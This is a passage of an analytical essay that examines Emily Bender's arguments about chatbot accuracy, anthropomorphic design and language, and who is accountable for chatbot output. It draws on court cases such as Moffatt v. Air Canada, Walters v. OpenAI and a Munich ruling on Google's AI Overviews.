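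They do support Bender's warning as she words it, since even the best models can solve a problem and then fail a similar one. They count against her stronger statement, in the Harvey Mudd lecture, that when a chatbot used for search gives correct output "this is just by chance". The next answer may still be false, but chance alone doesn't produce 97 correct answers in 100. A long record on similar questions is much better evidence about the next answer than a single correct answer, which is weak evidence on its own.

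In the same lecture Bender argued that a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. Presumably she means that people would stop checking the better one. If they stopped altogether, they would accept 5 wrong answers in every 100, and users of the worse chatbot would have to catch more than 45 of its 50 errors to accept fewer. Colombatto's participants were far less suspicious than that. The advice they saw was right only 62 percent of the time, yet they switched to it in 58 percent of the cases where it contradicted them, and they ended up no more accurate than they began. They might have grown warier if they had seen the advice fail, so Bender's comparison could hold where errors are obvious, but the more accurate chatbot is almost certainly safer where errors are hard to spot.

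### Disclosure, pronouns and the chat window

Bender wants designers to resist the reader's reflex to imagine a mind, not exploit it. She says the "bare minimum" is for a system to always make clear that it is a machine. This should stop people from mistaking a program for a person, but it doesn't remove the impression of a mind. Schimmelpfennig's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and so did Weizenbaum's secretary. Cheng and colleagues add that a disclosure can undercut itself. One chatbot's output included the claim that happiness was different "for an AI like me", which discloses that it is a machine but also suggests that it has a self to examine.

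Bender also says that chatbots should not speak in the first person, according to the headline of a March 2023 El País interview listed on her *Media* page. Following this advice would change a great deal of text. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that first-person pronouns were far more common than any other sign of personhood in the chatbot output it analyzed. It is unclear how much removing them would help, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed many features at once and can't isolate the effect of pronouns.

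Bender often advises against building a conversational interface at all. She argues that a successful one "will elicit credence" while hiding what the system can do. Her example is New York City's chatbot for legal questions. She thinks people needed a way to search roughly 2,000 city web pages, which would have taken them to the city's own wording.

The finding that humanlike design didn't raise trust doesn't test this advice, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared chatbots with other chatbots, while Bender is comparing a chatbot with a search page. A bigger obstacle is that people like the humanlike design she wants to remove. In the ten-country study, 76 percent said they would prefer a chatbot even more humanlike than the one they had just used.

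### Changing the words

Bender and Inie also want to change how people write about these systems. Their January 2026 essay cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may fool a lot of people, including himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands.

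In June, Bender and Inie (2026) followed with *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, a guide to alternative wording. They organize it by categories from a 2026 paper by Inie and colleagues, including words for thinking, emotion, communication and agency. They replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "chatbot" with "conversation simulator", and "hallucination" (a false statement presented as fact) with "undesirable output". They also advise writers to say what a chatbot is good for, not what it is good at, and that students used ChatGPT, not that ChatGPT assisted them. The last change also keeps attention on the people responsible.

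Bender had already helped test whether such wording affects trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga et al., 2024), she and her colleagues showed 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of fictional products, such as two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description, chosen at random, used anthropomorphizing language. Asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the anthropomorphized one in 51 percent of nearly 5,000 choices, which is not significantly different from half. The wording seemed to help some products, including personal assistants, and to appeal to people aged 61 to 65, but the team compared many products and groups, so a few differences could be due to chance.

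In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 815 people. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without anthropomorphic wording. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on issues such as job losses and safety testing. A separate text about the dangers of AI did shift opinions, so one reading session was enough to change them.

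Two studies, with 397 and 622 people, provide some evidence on the other side. König, Grgić-Hlača and their colleagues found that the term used for a decision-making system, such as "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", affected how complex it seemed and how much people trusted it. The term may matter more than the verbs used with it. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether years of exposure have an effect that a single sitting does not, and Bender and Inie worry about language that people meet every day.

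Bender and Inie admit that their substitutes can be "clunky" and longer than the usual terms, but say this isn't necessarily bad, because it makes people stop and think about what the technology does. That defense is fair for "automatic transcription", which is clearer than "speech recognition". It is weaker for "undesirable output", which could equally mean an insult or an overlong reply, so a writer still has to explain that the output was false. For "AI agent", a system that connects a language model to other software to do things like book flights, they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like the acronym, PUSM. McDermott wanted a name that proved nothing either way, but this one implies a judgment about the system.

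## Who answers for what the machine says

Bender and Inie want writers to name the people behind a chatbot, but they also wrote in their January 2026 essay that chatbots output text "that actually no one is accountable for". The idea goes back to the stochastic parrots paper. Bender and colleagues argued there that the risks of synthetic text arise because readers take text in their own language to express the intent of some person or group "who have accountability for what is said".

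They argued that someone has to answer for whether a text is true, and that knowing who that is helps readers work out what it means. "The bridge is safe" is a professional judgment from the engineer who inspected it, but little more than encouragement from a friend who wants to get across. The paper also describes a case in which readers held the wrong person accountable. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

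When a person's public commitment proves false, whether through a lie or a mistake, others can ask that person to retract it. That isn't possible with what Bender calls untethered generation, in which no person or organization controls the specific content of the text. Her examples include Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because it was repeating bigoted remarks, and the chatbot that replaced the National Eating Disorder Association's helpline in 2023 and promptly gave harmful advice. No one lied or was misinformed in these cases, because no one had made the claims. Bender asks which person or organization would want to be accountable for such text.

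Probably no company would want to answer for what its machine says, but restaurants don't want to answer for food poisoning either, and they still have to. Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, told two subcommittees of the US House Science Committee that ChatGPT's output "comes without any commitment to its contents" and that, at present, no one was accountable for synthetic media. She also asked for rules that would always make clear which person, corporation or other organization is accountable for harm from a system's output. So when she said no one was accountable, she was partly complaining about how things stood in 2023, and she thinks someone should be.

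### Two bad answers from a search engine

Bender's search examples show how she divides up a commitment when someone can be held to it. In March 2020, while helping an older relative with a medical question, she searched Google for "urgent care nurse line". Google returned snippets, which are short extracts from web pages. One described a line for enrolled patients only, and another described a line that actually handled questions about benefits.

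The health organizations that published those pages are committed to what they wrote, read in its full context. They never claimed that their phone lines would suit anyone who searched for a nurse. Bender argues that Google made that claim by presenting the extracts as an answer. In her view, linking an answer to a question is itself a public commitment. The answer could be wrong even if the pages were entirely accurate, and it led to time on hold with the wrong service.

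In another example, someone asks Google which language is the ugliest, and Google answers Kannada, a language of southern India. The question presupposes that some language is the ugliest. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, a version of the talk from April 2024, Bender compares it with "When did you stop smoking?", where anyone who gives a date has accepted that they used to smoke. By answering, Google adds the presupposition to the common ground and commits itself to the claim that Kannada is that language. A searcher who already held the prejudice finds it confirmed. A Kannada speaker has to read the insult and may conclude that everyone shares this view, since Google is repeating it.

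Probably no one at Google looked at either search. Software picked the extracts, as software picks ChatGPT's words, yet Bender holds Google accountable for the answers. Her account therefore implies that an organization can be committed to content that none of its staff chose, if it presents that content as an answer. A company that offers a language model through a chat window does much the same.

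The main difference is that a snippet comes from a page somebody wrote, so the page's author and Google share the commitment, while free chatbot output may have no such author. That seems to be a reason to hold the company to more of the commitment, not less. Bender could reply that Google's designers at least meant to extract a relevant answer, while a language model's developers meant only to produce plausible text. But New York City offered business owners its chatbot for legal questions, not as a source of plausible text.

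### What "accountable" can mean

Someone can be accountable for a sentence by presenting it as true and being ready to defend it or take it back. An organization can also be responsible for releasing a system to the public, and so for checking it, repairing it or switching it off. Legal liability is different from both, because a court can order a company to pay for a false statement that nobody there believed or even read.

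New York City offered answers to legal questions through a chatbot but refused to vouch for them. In 2024, journalists from two news outlets, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the chatbot's answers encouraged people to break the law. According to those answers, business owners could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords could turn away tenants who relied on federal housing assistance. The city left it running and changed the notice on the page. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the new notice told users to double-check the chatbot's information and not to use its responses as legal advice.

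The city was still responsible for running the chatbot, though a restaurant owner who followed its advice about tips would have been the one breaking the law. Mayor Eric Adams more or less accepted that responsibility when he said he had passed the journalists' story to his team and told them to fix the problems. They don't seem to have succeeded. The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity System Development* (2026), an audit of the wider project, found that the chatbot still appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information". In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end it and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had no date yet for taking it down, while VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* describes it as gone. Some accountability came through reporters,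 auditors and a budget gap, but it took almost two years.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Jake Moffatt $650.88 from Air Canada. He had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

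According to Bender's slides, Air Canada had to honor the policy that its chatbot had output. The tribunal's reasoning was narrower. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that it found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal treated the false statement as the airline's own, but it awarded damages for carelessness rather than enforcing the statement as a promise, so an airline that had tested its chatbot properly might owe nothing for the same mistake.

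Taken literally, "no one is accountable" is uncomfortably close to Air Canada's defense. Bender would reject that defense, since she told Congress that computer programs can't take responsibility. But a company could accept her description of untethered generation, agree that it had no control over the specific content, and argue that it therefore owes nothing. The tribunal's decision rules out that argument, because running the chatbot was enough to give Air Canada a duty to check it.

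### Defamation and the missing author

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT output accusing him of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, argues that the result is hard to dispute on its facts. Only one person received the accusation. He knew about ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings, and decided the claim was false before acting on it. Walters also couldn't show any recoverable damages. The case offers little guidance on what happens when a reader believes the output and passes it on.

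A regional court in Munich was tougher on Google in May 2026. The case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. A publishing house had found that searching for its name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and unanswered phone calls. The judgment, LG München I (2026), prohibits Google from repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

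This resembles Bender's analysis of the "ugliest language" example. The searcher supplies an assumption, and the generated answer confirms it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that the court relied on this point. An ordinary list of results points to what other people have written, and under German law the search company becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. An AI Overview affirms the query, reorganizes the sources and adds assertions found in none of them. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own content and held Google directly liable.

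According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also reasoned that treating overviews like search results would leave victims of machine-generated falsehoods with no legal remedy. Bender and the court both start from the fact that no outside author wrote the claim, but she concludes that no one is accountable for it, while the court concluded that Google had to be.

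The two courts also treated warnings differently. OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, partly because the reader had taken them seriously. In Munich, Google had labeled the text as an AI overview and put more information behind a menu, but the court held that users have no duty to check a self-contained answer with no visible warning. The court also noted that later searches produced different overviews, which expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. If Google made that change, it had more control over the text than it first seemed.

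The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). American law is also unsettled. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that a Delaware judge had allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over output from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. He alleges that the output included false accusations of sexual assault. The judge has not found that Google defamed him.

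State officials have also gone to court, though their allegations are unproven. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harms and is seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine has alleged unlawful practice of medicine over a Character.AI character presented as a psychiatrist.

Bender welcomed both suits in a 2026 episode of her podcast, *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?* She said "love to see it" of Florida's and that she was excited about Pennsylvania's. Her enthusiasm makes sense only if "no one is accountable" describes a failure to hold companies responsible rather than a permanent fact about synthetic text.

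### Finding someone to stand behind the words

Courts can make a company pay for a chatbot's false sentence without deciding that anyone asserted it. Stone and Stojnić also distinguish whether a chatbot's sentence is meaningful from whether the chatbot asserted it. This distinction is compatible with Bender's narrower claim that nobody vouched for the sentence.

One reply is that software can speak as a proxy for the people who make or run it, an idea that the philosopher Philip Nickel discussed in 2013 and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel took up in 2022. Similarly, a press officer's statement commits the minister, even if the minister was unaware of it at the time. On this view, someone can be held to the program's words without assuming that the program has intentions. The idea suits the old flight-booking system well, because its designers decided its wording.

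The idea of a proxy is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A press officer has a brief and can ring the minister when a question falls outside it. A language model will produce a fluent reply on nearly any subject, including many on which nobody has authorized it to speak for them. It may also be unclear whose proxy the chatbot is. New York's chatbot carried the city's name but ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. A warning not to rely on the chatbot's answers weakens the comparison further, because a press officer who attached one to every statement would commit the minister to very little.

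It is easier to hold people to synthetic text when they publish it under their own name. Bender has described watching a recording of a congressional hearing and being surprised that a Republican would say what she was hearing, until the speaker revealed that ChatGPT had generated the opening statement. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she called it odd that people would let synthetic text speak for them where it matters. But a politician who reads out a statement is normally committed to it, whether an aide or a program drafted it. The late disclosure makes that commitment a little less clear here, because listeners could take the text as a demonstration of what ChatGPT can do.

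When someone adopts a machine's words, the person accountable for them has at least seen them, which the proxy account does not ensure, but that person may not know whether the words are true. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT output because unverified answers were overwhelming the volunteers who checked quality. The site depended on people posting what they knew to be accurate. Someone who pastes in an unchecked answer isn't exactly lying and may not be misinformed either, since they may have no view on whether it is true. They have still publicly put the answer forward, and others can fairly blame them for not checking it.

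People can also attach the wrong name to a text. In August 2023 the author Jane Friedman reported that someone had uploaded books of synthetic text to Amazon under her name, and Goodreads then added them to her profile. She had not adopted any of it, yet she had to draw on her social media following to get the problem fixed. In a private chat, no person reads the reply before the user does. Nobody has adopted it unless the company counts as having done so in advance, which is roughly what the Munich court decided about AI Overviews.

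Developers also now publish rules for how their models should answer. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October. People wrote these documents and the companies stand behind them, so a critic can cite OpenAI's own commitment to honesty when ChatGPT's output is false. The documents also make it harder to claim that developers want only engagement or a plausible continuation from a chatbot. But a developer can want its model's output to be honest without vouching for each sentence. A newspaper's code of ethics doesn't guarantee that every front page is accurate, and the editor is still responsible for printing corrections.

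### In whose name

The wording of "no one is accountable" is part of the problem. Bender and Inie object to wording that hides the people behind a system, and Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the same case about legislation. A law that refers to AI making a decision obscures the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. Lawmakers could specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it and what thresholds it uses, instead of writing that "AI verifies identity".

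The phrase "no one is accountable" hides the same people. Bender and Inie clearly believe that such people exist, because in the same essay they complain that anthropomorphizing language shields "the people responsible for developing the systems". A less striking but more accurate wording, which a company couldn't use as an excuse, would be that nobody vouched for the text and that the company supplying it should answer for it.

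Bender's practical advice is better on this than her slogan. She tells designers to ask who is accountable for the system's output, whom readers will attribute it to, and when an organization should be comfortable with untethered generation in its name. She also asks about bots that have no obvious operator. Someone used a GPT-3 program to post automated replies on Reddit, including on conspiracy theories and suicide, and people noticed only because it posted so much. Air Canada and Google were easy to find, but when nobody can trace the operator, "no one is accountable" is almost literally true, and a rule assigning liability won't help much unless someone can enforce it.

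Where good sources already exist, Bender prefers search to a generated answer, because a link takes the reader to an organization that wrote the words and can correct them. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held that AI Overviews don't need the legal protection that search engines enjoy, because links already make the web navigable. The nurse-line search shows that having a source isn't enough when a search company takes an extract out of context, so Bender's advice works best with links to whole pages. It is no use to someone who wants help drafting a new letter.

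She also wants the law to require accountability for content. Her testimony asks that someone be accountable for "any harm caused by that output". Read literally, this is stricter than the Air Canada decision, because a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would still be accountable for harm caused by an occasional false sentence. That would be expensive for anyone offering a chatbot that will discuss anything, but much less so for a company that limits its chatbot to subjects where it is willing to take responsibility for the answers.
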